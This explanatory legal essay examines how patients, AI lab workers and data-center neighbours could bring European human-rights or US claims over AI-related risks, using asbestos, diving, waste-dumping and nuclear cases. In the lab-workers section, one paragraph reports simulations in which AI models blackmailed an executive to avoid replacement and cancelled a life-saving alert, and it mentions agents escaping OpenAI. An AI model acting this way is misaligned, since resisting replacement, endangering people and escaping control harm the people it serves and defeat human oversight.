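People who survive a threat to their lives can sometimes rely on the right to life. The Strasbourg court set out the rule for accidents in *Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase v Romania* (2019), brought by a man who had been badly hurt in a car crash. As the European Court of Human Rights summarises it in its Article 2 guide, the article applies to a survivor in either of two situations:

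- the activity was dangerous by its very nature and put the person's life at real and imminent risk; or
- the person's injuries were seriously life-threatening.

Mr Tănase's injuries were serious enough for Article 2 to apply, but he lost because the Court found that Romania had investigated the crash adequately.

The Court has applied Article 2 to other survivors. In *Makuchyan and Minasyan v Azerbaijan and Hungary* (2020), a man had tried to break down the applicant's door with an axe while threatening to kill him. In *Aftanache v Romania* (2020), medical staff had refused to give a diabetic man in a precarious condition his usual insulin. *Aftanache* is the more useful precedent for a hospital patient because the danger came from missing a treatment rather than from violence.

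A survivor must also show that the state was at fault. When a hospital has failed to provide emergency treatment, the Court looks for a systemic problem that the authorities knew or should have known about, that resulted from a failure to regulate properly, and that harmed the patient. A doctor's mistake or poor coordination is not normally enough. Weak rules do not breach Article 2 merely because they might harm somebody in the future.

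### A dialysis patient's complaint

People with kidney failure usually need dialysis three times a week. A machine removes excess fluid, potassium and waste from their blood. Without dialysis, most would die within weeks, and some within days.

Suppose ransomware closed a man's dialysis unit for eight days last year. The nearest other unit was full, so he missed two sessions. Potassium built up in his blood, his heartbeat became dangerously irregular, and emergency doctors saved his life. Two years earlier, inspectors had warned the health ministry that hospitals were using software too old to receive security updates, and the ministry had done nothing.

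He has a good complaint about what happened to him because his condition was life-threatening, he has records to prove it, and the ministry knew about a problem that affected many hospitals. If the other unit had treated him on time, he would have had only a worrying week and some long drives, and Article 2 probably would not apply.

He also wants to complain that the government lets companies release AI models that could help someone close every hospital in the region at once. To do this, he needs to show that the harm he has already suffered makes a future violation likely. The women in *KlimaSeniorinnen* had lived through heatwaves, but the Court did not accept them as victims.

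The US Supreme Court considered more directly whether past harm entitles someone to an order against future harm in *City of Los Angeles v Lyons* (1983). Police officers had stopped Adolph Lyons over a broken tail light and choked him until he lost consciousness. He could sue for damages, but the Court ruled five to four that he could not seek an order against chokeholds, because he had not shown that the police were likely to choke him again. The dialysis patient is in a better position because they have to return to the same unit about 150 times a year, whereas Lyons might never have met those officers again.

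But another attack on his hospital is far from certain. The ransomware researchers found that roughly 4 percent of American hospitals were attacked over six years, or about 1 in 150 a year. If AI made attacks ten times as common, that would be about 1 in 15 a year, or close to an even chance over ten years. An attack on some hospital is practically certain, but he has to show that one is likely to affect him. The earlier attack helps his case only a little, because his hospital may still have the same weaknesses or may have fixed them.

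He might get some protection for the future without winning this part of the case. When the Strasbourg court finds a violation, the state must take general measures to prevent similar ones. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, supervises those measures. A judgment about last year's attack could therefore lead to better security in every hospital in the country. It would probably not lead to rules on AI models, because the measures have to address the failure the court found.

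### Ordinary cybercrime or catastrophic AI risk

The government would say that the dialysis patient has proved only a risk of ordinary cybercrime. Ransomware killed patients before criminals had capable AI models, and the NCSC says that attackers are exploiting old weaknesses. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's head, Richard Horne, as saying that the risk has grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because AI can find long-neglected flaws on a huge scale. New software, offline backups and a guaranteed place at another dialysis unit would protect the patient whether or not an attacker used AI.

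This objection is strong because the Court normally lets a state choose how to meet a positive obligation, so a government that has neglected one measure can still comply by taking another. Even if the patient proved that attacks threaten his life, he could not insist that the state license AI models if better hospital security would reduce the risk enough.

The dialysis patient's best reply is that an attack on every hospital at once would be a different kind of danger. In the American study, other hospitals took in most of the patients whom an attacked hospital could not treat, and he survived because an emergency department was open. If every unit in a country with 30,000 dialysis patients closed for three weeks, thousands of them would probably die, and a guaranteed place at another unit would not help. He would also remain at greater risk than his neighbours in a very severe attack,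 because most people could survive a month without a working hospital and he probably could not. The transplant patient, by contrast, would be at little more risk than other people in the deadliest epidemics.

AI-driven attacks may be harder to stop than WannaCry, which disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and other health trusts at the same time. Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths, which the government could cite as evidence that the risk is low. But WannaCry was a fixed program, and a security researcher stopped it within hours by finding a switch in its code. According to the FBI, AI-driven attacks commonly change failed attempts rapidly and use newly discovered passwords.

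That account of how a catastrophe could happen is plausible and would probably satisfy the German court's demand for a coherent explanation, but it does not show that a catastrophe is likely. The patient has proved that losing one hospital for eight days nearly killed him, but he has little evidence that anyone will manage to close all the hospitals. The Court would probably decide his case on the hospital's security and see no need to consider whether the government should regulate AI.

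## Workers at AI laboratories

Employees of the companies that build advanced AI can say much more about the technology than the dialysis patient, who mainly knows his hospital. They see test results that outsiders do not, and some of them think the technology might kill everyone. Workers have won cases at the European Court of Human Rights over hazards at work. Those cases help AI researchers less than one might expect, but a researcher whose contract forbids her to talk about a danger has a different and stronger complaint.

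### Asbestos, deep-sea diving and nuclear tests

The Maltese government controlled a ship repair yard, Malta Drydocks, where employees worked with asbestos for decades. One of them, Mr Attard, worked there from 1959 to 1974 and died in 2006 of mesothelioma, a rare cancer associated with asbestos. His family and other former workers complained to the European Court of Human Rights in *Brincat and Others v Malta* (2014). The government said the dangers had only come to international attention in the late 1970s. The court disagreed, finding that the government knew or ought to have known of them by the early 1970s. The applicants had listed hundreds of publications on asbestos from 1930 onwards, many of them in British medical journals, and Maltese doctors often continued their studies in Britain.

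Malta should have protected the workers by law and told them about the risk. It passed no rules specifically about asbestos until the 2000s, and the only practical protection it could point to was masks that experts had called inadequate. The Court held that Malta had violated Mr Attard's right to life.

Nearly all the surviving workers had breathing problems and plaques in their lungs, but the Court found that these conditions were not life-threatening and would not inevitably lead to mesothelioma. Article 2, the right to life, therefore did not apply to them, and they won under Article 8 instead. Since workers with asbestos damage in their lungs could not rely on the right to life, a healthy software engineer will find it hard to do so.

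The second case concerned divers who worked for the oil industry in the Norwegian North Sea between 1965 and 1990. A diver who returns to normal pressure too quickly can get decompression sickness, so diving companies used timetables called decompression tables to set the pace. They kept the tables secret because a faster one gave them a commercial advantage. In 1984 Norway's petroleum regulator wrote that it had gone through most of the tables in use and found the differences between them "disturbing", but it did not tell the divers. After a dive to 1,000 feet, the fastest table brought a diver back to normal pressure almost a week sooner than the slowest.

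In *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013), seven disabled divers complained to the European Court of Human Rights. The judges unanimously accepted that Norway's safety rules and inspections had been good enough overall, but held by five votes to two that Norway had violated Article 8 because it should have made the diving companies disclose their decompression tables and should have passed on its own concerns. Experts disagreed at the time about the long-term effects of diving, and the Court thought this uncertainty called for "a very cautious approach". The Court also rejected Norway's arguments that the duty to inform covers only risks that have already materialised and does not extend to risks at work.

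The Court awarded each diver only 8,000 euros. But one of them, Magn Muledal, says in the Council of Europe's *Vilnes and others v. Norway* that the judgment led to negotiations that brought several hundred divers compensation and an apology from parliament.

The applicant in the European Court of Human Rights case *L.C.B. v. the United Kingdom* (1998) was the daughter of a Royal Air Force catering assistant. Her father had served at Christmas Island, in the Pacific, during four British nuclear tests in 1957 and 1958. She was born in 1966 and developed leukaemia when she was about four. She argued that the government should have warned her parents that her father's exposure to radiation might affect her health.

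The European Court of Human Rights found that radiation readings from the island had given the authorities reason to believe that her father was safe. They had to warn the family without being asked only if it seemed likely at the time that his exposure might have created a real risk to her health. She lost because scientists had not established that a father's exposure causes leukaemia in a child he conceives later. Two of the servicemen brought their own case, *McGinley and Egan v United Kingdom* (1998). The Court could not consider their complaint that nobody had monitored their exposure, partly because the tests took place before Britain accepted its jurisdiction.

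The risks from AI fall somewhere between those in the divers' case and the daughter's. Everyone agreed that a bad decompression table could injure a diver, and the secret tables contained the information he needed to judge the danger. A company's unpublished tests of whether its model can help someone make a pathogen resemble those tables. The risk that a system escapes control and kills everyone is closer to the unproven link in *L.C.B.*, although governments today have had far more warnings about AI than Britain had in the 1960s about the danger to servicemen's children.

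### What would change if the worker resigned

The dockyard workers and the divers faced hazards that most people outside their workplaces did not. A man who left Malta Drydocks was no longer exposed to its asbestos, and a diver who took an office job no longer risked decompression sickness. But an AI researcher who resigns because she fears extinction is as likely to die in the catastrophe as before. She is in the same position as the teacher. She knows more about AI, but expertise did not give Hunt standing in Hawaii.

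A laboratory worker could argue that a runaway system would attack its developers first, because they are the people most able to switch it off. Simulations that Anthropic published in 2025 give this some support. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace them, and in a more contrived version, many of them cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved his life. But these were simulations, and the agents that escaped from OpenAI in July 2026 left its staff alone, so a court would probably call her argument conjecture. Dying first would also make little difference to her if the system went on to kill everyone.

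### Threats against staff and dangerous experiments

Some employees face a danger that other people don't. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay inside, after learning that a man once associated with the protest group Stop AI might want to hurt them. In April 2026 San Francisco police arrested a man they accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters.

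If something similar happened in a European country, *Osman* would suit the employees well. The police would know who had made the threat and whom he wanted to hurt. Like the family in *R.R. and Others v Hungary*, the employees would not have to wait for an attack. But their complaint would be about policing. An arsonist endangers the people in a building whether or not he is right about AI, so a judgment in their favour would lead to better protection for them and not to safer models. (Attacks on computing sites raise a related problem for the people who live near them.)

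Biological testing is more relevant, although evaluators mostly use written questions or harmless organisms to find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A technician asked by a company to test an AI-designed change to a dangerous virus would be among the first people to catch it if something went wrong. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, caught the disease and died. Her mother, the only other person infected, survived.

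The technician's exposure, unlike the software engineer's, comes from her job, but she would have difficulty showing that the state was at fault. Some of the Norwegian divers had taken part in experimental dives, and they lost that part of their case because they had received information beforehand and the responsible bodies had approved the dives on medical and ethical grounds. The technician would therefore need to show that her government allowed such experiments without proper review, or without making her employer explain the risk. If she won, stricter containment rules would also protect the public from an accident at her laboratory, but they would not stop the company from releasing the model that designed the virus.

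### Whether employees accept the risk

A government would surely object that AI researchers chose their well-paid jobs, knew about the danger and are helping to create it. Malta made a similar argument, saying that anyone in a shipyard would be fully aware of the hazards and that employees who chose to work on ships containing asbestos received a special allowance. The Court pointed out that the first claim was hard to reconcile with the government's claim that it had long been unaware of the dangers itself. It gave the allowance no weight because the government had not shown that any applicant had been entitled to it or had accepted it. That leaves open whether well-documented danger money could count against a worker.

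Consent also requires information. Norway's Supreme Court held that the divers could not have accepted after-effects they did not know about, and the European Court of Human Rights took this as a starting point. A senior AI researcher would find it harder to claim that she was uninformed. Her chief executive may have publicly estimated the chance of disaster, and she may have written the company's risk assessment herself. The objection that workers consented to the risk is weaker for a canteen worker, or for an engineer whose employer shares test results only with a small team.

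The researcher can more convincingly reply that consent to a danger means little unless a person could have avoided the danger by refusing. A diver could refuse a dive, but a researcher who refuses to build a dangerous system is still at risk when somebody else builds it. By arguing this, however, she also concedes that her job is not what puts her at risk.

Helping to create the danger would probably not disqualify an AI laboratory worker from being a victim, because Article 2 protects "everyone". A judge might still ask why she had not stopped doing the work.

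### Choosing between silence and punishment

A free speech complaint under Article 10 of the Convention avoids most of these problems. The applicants in *Dudgeon* and *S.A.S.* had to obey a law or risk prosecution, and the Court has extended the reasoning in those cases to people who face such a dilemma because of their work.

In *Michaud v France* (2012), a lawyer challenged a rule that required him to report clients he suspected of laundering money. Nobody had disciplined him, but the European Court of Human Rights accepted him as a victim because he had to either follow the rule and give up his idea of professional confidentiality, or ignore it and risk losing his right to practise. The rule came from the National Bar Council but had the force of law. Mr Michaud lost the case because the Court found the rule justified.

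In *Altuğ Taner Akçam v Turkey* (2011), the applicant was a historian who wrote about the mass killing of Armenians in 1915. Turkish law made it a crime to denigrate "Turkishness", and nationalists had lodged criminal complaints against him, which prosecutors investigated and dropped. The government argued that he had little to fear, since the justice ministry had authorised only 80 of 1,025 requests to prosecute under this law. The European Court of Human Rights still accepted him as a victim, because fear of another investigation had already made him hold back in his academic work.

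Mr Akçam had already lost some of his freedom to write, even though prosecutors might never have charged him. The European Court of Human Rights adds in its summary on potential victims that even a minimal risk of prosecution can be enough to make someone a victim, but a non-existent risk is not. A complaint of this kind has a great advantage over those about pandemics and cyberattacks, which depend on future harm. An AI researcher who keeps quiet about a failed safety test because she fears the consequences of speaking is suffering the harm now, so she does not have to prove that AI will ever kill anyone.

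### Secrecy imposed by a private employer

Mr Michaud and Mr Akçam challenged rules with the force of law, whereas the researcher's duty of secrecy comes from a contract with a company. Because the Convention binds only the state, she would have to show how the state contributes to her silence. If revealing a trade secret is a crime in her country, and the exceptions do not clearly cover her, her position is close to Mr Akçam's. If she risks only dismissal or a claim for damages, she must argue that the state fails to protect her from her employer, or that its courts would help the employer to punish her.

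The Court accepts arguments of this kind in principle. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 10 Whistle-blowing* (2026), another registry summary, confirms that private-sector employees who reveal wrongdoing can rely on Article 10. In *Akçam* the Court also said that interference by private parties "acting without proper control" can discourage debate. But the leading whistleblower cases concern people who had already spoken and suffered for it. For example, the applicant in *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023) was an employee of the accounting firm PwC whom national courts had convicted for leaking tax documents. A researcher who has said nothing would be asking the Court to combine these cases with *Michaud*, which is plausible but new. Her case would be stronger if she first asked a national court to declare that she may speak, because a refusal would give her a decision by the state to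 complain about.

She would then have to show that her warning deserves protection. The Court considers:

- whether she used the right channel;
- whether the information is authentic;
- whether she acts in good faith;
- how far the information is in the public interest;
- what damage the disclosure would do; and
- how severe the punishment is.

The Court normally expects employees to go to their superiors first and to the public only as a last resort, but they may go outside the company if the internal channel is unreliable or they are likely to face retaliation. The information need not reveal a crime. It can concern lawful but reprehensible conduct, or sometimes a matter of public controversy, though the public interest then carries less weight. This matters for AI because a company may break no law by releasing a model that its own staff consider dangerous. The Court weighs the public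 interest against the damage that disclosure does to a private employer and to the wider public. A researcher would have a good case if she told a regulator that her company's safeguards had failed, but a very weak one if she published the pathogen instructions they had failed to block.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "right to warn". They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to stop using contracts to suppress criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to warn the board, regulators and independent experts, and to let staff go public if that failed.

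A few weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that under OpenAI's exit documents, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the letter, had refused to make this promise although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the reports, OpenAI said that it would not enforce such terms.

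California has since met part of the letter's demands. SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing or contractually silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The danger does not have to be illegal. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. But the rule covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, and protects reports to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, not to the press.

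Since August 2026, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders and former staff if they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. They may report straight to a regulator, and they may go public if they reasonably believe the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. However, the directive covers only breaches of EU law, so it does not protect someone who reports a dangerous but lawful decision.

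Because these laws make it safer to speak, they weaken a complaint to Strasbourg. A researcher who may lawfully take her concern to a regulator does not face Mr Michaud's choice. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the law already protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety through the proper channels, and it overrides contract terms that forbid such reports. The best applicant would be someone in a European country whose warning no such law protects, for example because she wants to report a reckless release that breaks no rule. Most of the leading laboratories are in the United States, which is not a party to the Convention, so few of their staff could bring this complaint.

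If the researcher won, she would be free to speak, but the government would not have to regulate AI. She might be more useful to someone else's right-to-life complaint.

### What workers could tell a court

The Maltese workers were able to use published medical research to prove what their government should have known. AI companies keep many test results private, so an employee might be the only person able to say what a test found and when the company told the government. She could tell the transplant patient's lawyers how much a model helped novices with virology and how often its safeguards failed. She could also explain which precautions the company had considered, what they would have cost and why managers rejected them. This would help to show that the state could reasonably have required those precautions. The Norwegian regulator's 1984 letter helped the divers in a similar way, because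 it showed that officials were worried about the tables when they should have been warning people.

There is some precedent for workers helping with someone else's lawsuit. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked a US court to consider their evidence in Elon Musk's case against the company's restructuring. A government would look for reasons to discount such witnesses, for example a grudge against a former employer or shares in a rival, so documents would be stronger evidence than opinions. Employees also cannot prove that the danger is likely to reach a particular claimant.

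Whistleblower laws mainly protect reports to employers and authorities, so a worker who handed confidential files to a private claimant's lawyers might lose that protection. It would be safer for a former employee to tell the lawyers, as far as her contract allowed, which documents to ask for, and for the lawyers then to ask a national court to order the company to produce them.

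## Residents near data centers

Unlike most AI researchers, people who live beside a data center, a building full of the computers that train and run AI systems, can point to dangers that depend on where they live. Some are already in court. Generators on the site may pollute the air, a saboteur or a foreign army may attack the building, and the AI that runs inside it may cause a catastrophe. Living nearby helps a good deal with a claim about pollution but very little with one about an AI catastrophe.

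### The gas turbines around Memphis

The best-known dispute concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. xAI built two large data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, and brought in gas turbines on trailers to power them. At the first site, it ran turbines without permits for about a year, until the county health department issued permits for 15 of them in July 2025. For the second, Colossus 2, it put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

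In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and a subsidiary under the Clean Air Act, a federal law that lets private citizens enforce pollution rules. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), they allege that the companies installed gas turbines without permits between August and December 2025, and that there were at least 27 by April. They also allege that the turbines could together emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

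Later figures are higher. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) relies on emails from regulators, and adds that about 94 percent of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black. *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (Tom's Hardware) gives the alleged emissions as more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The extra turbines may explain the higher emissions figures.

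Mississippi's regulator told xAI in July 2025 that it needed no permits because the turbines sat on trailers and each would stay less than a year. On 30 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that the regulator had given this advice, but held that it did not bind the court and that the plant was not a "mobile source" under the federal rules. She also rejected xAI's argument that citizen lawsuits under the Act are unconstitutional, because these plaintiffs "sue on their own behalf".

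The US Justice Department has tried to stop the case too, but the court refused its first attempt on 19 October. Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the lawsuit. The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

The NAACP has avoided most of the problems that defeated Hunt in Hawaii. Smog affects some people much more than others, Congress has authorised this kind of lawsuit, and an order to install pollution controls would help the people who breathe the air. But the judge does not have to consider what xAI's models might do, and the NAACP could win everything it wants without making those models any safer.

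### How much harm the pollution does

The best-known estimate of the health damage comes from *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), by Yuelin Han and colleagues. It projects that American data centers could contribute to about 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms and 1,300 early deaths nationwide in 2030, at a cost of more than $20 billion. The projections use COBRA, a US Environmental Protection Agency model that estimates how much emissions from power plants and generators raise pollution in each county, then uses medical research to convert that increase into illnesses, deaths and costs.

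Much of this harm would come from the power plants that supply the grid, so many of the victims would live far from any data center. A separate estimate for the backup generators at data centers in Virginia is 14,000 cases of asthma symptoms and 13 to 19 deaths a year, assuming that the generators emit a tenth of what their permits allow.

Evidence from Memphis is mixed. Researchers at the University of Tennessee compared satellite data from before and after xAI arrived and found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near its first site had risen by 79 percent. However, this increase was in peak rather than average levels, and the area already had a good deal of industry. Tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they lasted only two days and did not measure ozone.

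These figures don't identify anyone a data center has made ill. A model can estimate that pollution will kill 13 people in a state of almost nine million, but it can't identify them. Until recently, this would have been a serious obstacle to a right-to-life complaint at the European Court of Human Rights.

### The mapped zone in Cannavacciuolo v Italy

From at least the late 1980s, criminal groups, businesses and private individuals dumped, buried and burned waste, much of it hazardous, in the countryside around Naples and Caserta in southern Italy. The area became known as the *Terra dei Fuochi*, the Land of Fires. Between 2013 and 2015, government directives listed 90 municipalities as affected. About 2.9 million people live in them, roughly half the region's population.

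In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), 41 people and five associations complained that Italy had failed to protect the residents' lives. Some of the people had cancer or had lost relatives to it, and others were not ill. The government replied that nobody had proved scientifically that the waste had caused any particular person's disease, and that cancer has many possible causes.

The European Court of Human Rights did not require that proof to find that Italy had violated the right to life. It said that unregulated dumping and burning of hazardous waste is inherently dangerous, and that the authorities had known about it since the early 1990s at the latest. Studies published in 2004 and 2005 had found rising cancer rates where this was happening. They did not establish a definite link, but they raised concerns serious enough to require action. The court therefore found that the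 risk to life was real.

The risk was also imminent, because the applicants had long lived amid "ongoing, omnipresent and unavoidable" pollution in municipalities that the state itself had identified. Once they had shown exposure to such a risk, they did not need to connect it to a specific illness. Corina Heri, writing for Strasbourg Observers, calls this a risk-based approach to causality. It is far more generous than the approach in the Maltese asbestos case, where damaged lungs were not enough.

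The Court also explained that scientific uncertainty did not excuse Italy, because a state's duty to protect life includes investigating how serious a danger is. If a lack of evidence removed the duty, a government could escape it by failing to investigate. An applicant in an AI case would cite this passage if her government had never tested the models on its market. But the Court was addressing a danger that officials had known about for decades, and people were already breathing the smoke.

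Nine applicants lost because they, or the relatives they complained about, had not lived in a listed municipality. Some lived across a road or a bridge from one, or in a town that listed municipalities surrounded on every side. They pointed out that smoke and polluted water don't stop at a boundary. An Italian Senate committee had even said that the list rested on presumptions, and that places left off it might be polluted too. The Court acknowledged these arguments, but found that it did not have enough evidence that the nine were affected, and it would not second-guess the authorities' choice of municipalities. ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025) treats their exclusion as one of the most significant parts of the ruling. (The Court also rejected the five associations.)

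The list therefore established much of what the applicants had to prove. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court had worried about a class that could include "virtually anybody". The Italian class was also enormous, but it had a clear geographic boundary, and anyone could use proof of address to show whether she lived inside it. According to a press release by the European Court of Human Rights, another 36 applications from about 4,700 people trying to use the same argument were pending, and the Court adjourned them for two years while Italy drew up a strategy for the whole area.

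This suggests that a large number of potential claimants would not by itself defeat a claim over AI risk. But residents' claims may depend on which areas a government has listed as affected. Italy listed the municipalities for its own purposes, including the testing of farmland, and apparently not to help anyone sue. A government that lists only a small area, or none, makes it harder for residents to prove that they are exposed. Although the Court would not let Italy benefit from its slowness in investigating the danger, it rejected the claims of people who lived just outside the listed municipalities.

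A resident who lived beside gas turbines in Europe could probably find a usable map, because European Union law requires member states to divide their territory into air quality zones and publish measurements for them. She would still have to show that the turbines were dangerous enough to engage the right to life, and a few years of nitrogen oxides are not obviously comparable to decades of dioxins and heavy metals. She would have a stronger claim under Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life. In *L.F. and Others v Italy* (2025), the Court found that Italy had violated that article after people living near a polluting foundry complained.

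### The neighbours of Swiss nuclear plants

The Italian waste was already in the ground when the applicants complained. A data center that might one day cause a disaster is more like a nuclear plant that has not had an accident. People living near two Swiss nuclear plants took their cases to the European Court of Human Rights, where the maps only partly helped them.

In 1990 the operator of the Mühleberg nuclear plant, near Bern, asked to run it indefinitely and to produce 10 percent more power. More than 28,000 people objected, most of them from Germany and Austria. The Swiss government agreed to hear those who lived in zone 1, the official emergency area closest to the plant, but not those much further away. It then rejected all the objections and extended the licence to 2002. No Swiss court could review its decision.

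Ten residents of zone 1, who lived four to five kilometres from the reactor, brought *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997). They complained to the European Court of Human Rights that they had no access to a court, which Article 6 of the Convention guarantees in disputes about civil rights. They did not ask it to rule that the plant violated their right to life. The Swiss government argued that the residents were not victims because the consequences they feared were too remote. The judges unanimously rejected this argument because the government had accepted the residents' right to object.

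The residents nevertheless lost by twelve votes to eight. The majority held that Article 6 did not apply because they had not shown that the plant put each of them in serious danger, or that this danger was "specific and, above all, imminent". It found the link between the licence and their physical safety too remote.

Judge Pettiti, writing for seven of the eight dissenters, thought it absurd to expect people to prove an imminent danger before they could have a hearing. He asked whether the locals had to be irradiated first. He also quoted the residents' good argument for why they differed from everyone else. The authorities had given them iodine tablets in advance, to reduce the radiation they would absorb, but planned to give tablets to people further away only after an accident. Officials evidently expected that some accidents would reach the neighbours before there was time to hand out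 tablets.

The neighbours of a second plant, Beznau II, tried again with a detailed expert report on its safety. The original applicants were eight associations and 25 individuals. Twelve of the individuals lived in zone 1, five lived in zone 2, which extended to 20 kilometres from the plant, and some lived elsewhere in Switzerland. In *Greenpeace Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), the European Commission of Human Rights, which then decided which applications could proceed, considered the zone 1 residents separately from the other applicants. Only those twelve reached the Court.

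In *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), the Court found no important difference from the Mühleberg case. The expert report criticised the plant's cooling, fire protection and emergency power, but did not show a specific and imminent danger to the applicants. According to the summary on Lexploria, the Court also suspected that the applicants wanted judges, rather than the government, to make the final decision on whether nuclear plants should run. A government would surely raise the same objection to a complaint against a data center.

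These cases were about access to a court, so they do not settle when the right to life applies. They do show that residents can use an official zone to prove who would suffer first in an accident, but not that an accident is likely. The Italians won because their zone marked where harm was already happening. If a government drew an emergency zone around a data center, the residents would be in much the same position as the neighbours of Mühleberg.

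### Data centers as targets

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, making the danger of an attack much less hypothetical. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third data center in Bahrain. Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). They disrupted about 60 of its services in the region (The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*), and also affected banks and payment systems.

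The newsletter article *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes the strikes as possibly the first time anyone has targeted data centers in a war. It adds that the US military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's model Claude. Iranian state media said Iran struck the Bahrain data center because Amazon supports the US military, according to torre.news' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026).

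Saboteurs can also harm the neighbours of a technology site without entering it. In September 2025 arsonists burned cables on electricity pylons in south-east Berlin. An anonymous letter claimed that the target was a nearby technology park, but about 50,000 homes and businesses lost power.

More attacks may follow if governments come to see advanced AI as a threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if a country fears a rival is close to building an overwhelmingly powerful AI, it could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing the rival's data centers. They recommend building large data centers far from cities so that such an attack would kill fewer people. Residents of a suburb with a large data center could cite this advice as a reason for concern.

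Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a similar fear in December 1983 (BVerfGE 66, 39). The government had agreed to let the United States station Pershing II and cruise missiles in West Germany. The complainants said this endangered their lives because the Soviet Union might strike first to destroy the missiles. The court rejected their complaints. It reasoned that whether the missiles made an attack more or less likely depended on decisions in Moscow, for which German authorities were not responsible under the Basic Law. The judges also had no legal standard for predicting those decisions, so they left the assessment to the politicians in charge of foreign and defence policy.

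Four years later the same court ruled on American chemical weapons stored in West Germany (BVerfGE 77, 170). The complainants feared the depots and transports themselves, as well as enemy attacks on them. The court confirmed that individuals could rely on the state's duty to protect life, but it rejected their complaints. The decision established the lenient standard later applied to the particle collider, under which a state fails in its duty only if its precautions are almost useless. The depots' locations were secret, so residents had to guess whether they lived near one. The government did not confirm until 1990 that the weapons were at Clausen, a village in Rhineland-Palatinate.

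A complaint about an attack on a data center would face both objections, because a foreign government would decide whether to attack, and the host government would say that its precautions were at least not useless. In Strasbourg, the resident might do a little better if she complained about the site. The Court has required states to consider the safety of people who live below a reservoir or beside a waste tip, so a government that let a company build a military data center next to a block of flats might have to explain why. She would have a strong complaint if officials ignored a specific warning, as they did before the school siege in Beslan. But a court would respond by requiring guards, shelters or a different location, and the same model could then run somewhere else.

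### How neighbours in Duke Power challenged a law about catastrophe

A resident who can prove that a data center harms her might try to use that harm to bring a complaint about the AI catastrophe she fears. The US Supreme Court allowed something like this in 1978.

Nuclear power companies told Congress in the 1950s that they would not build plants if a serious accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which by the 1970s limited total compensation for any one accident to $560 million. An environmental group, a labour union and 40 people who lived near two planned plants in North and South Carolina sued the power company and the nuclear regulator. They argued that the limit was unconstitutional because the victims of a catastrophe might get only a fraction of their losses.

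No catastrophe had happened, and an official study put the chance of one at about one in a million per reactor per year. This made it difficult, at least in theory, for anyone to challenge the Act before an accident, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Accidents and Bookies* observed after the plaintiffs had won in the lower court. The plaintiffs got around this by relying on the everyday effects of the plants, which would release small amounts of radiation and warm two lakes that people used for recreation.

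In *Duke Power v Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted this argument in three steps:

1. The warm lakes and the routine radiation were real injuries to the neighbours. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether the fear of an accident would have been enough.
2. The Act caused those injuries, because without the limit on compensation the company would probably not have finished or operated the plants.
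3. The injuries did not have to be the ones that made the Act unconstitutional. Outside taxpayers' lawsuits, a plaintiff needed only an injury and a substantial likelihood that winning would prevent or remedy it.

The Court also saw no reason to wait for an accident. Scientists would learn a great deal about reactors from one, but it would not help judges decide the legal question. The warm water had given the neighbours grounds to sue, but the Court upheld the Act. The justices reasoned that limiting compensation was a rational way to encourage private companies, particularly because an accident whose damages exceeded the limit was extremely unlikely and Congress had promised to take whatever further action was necessary.

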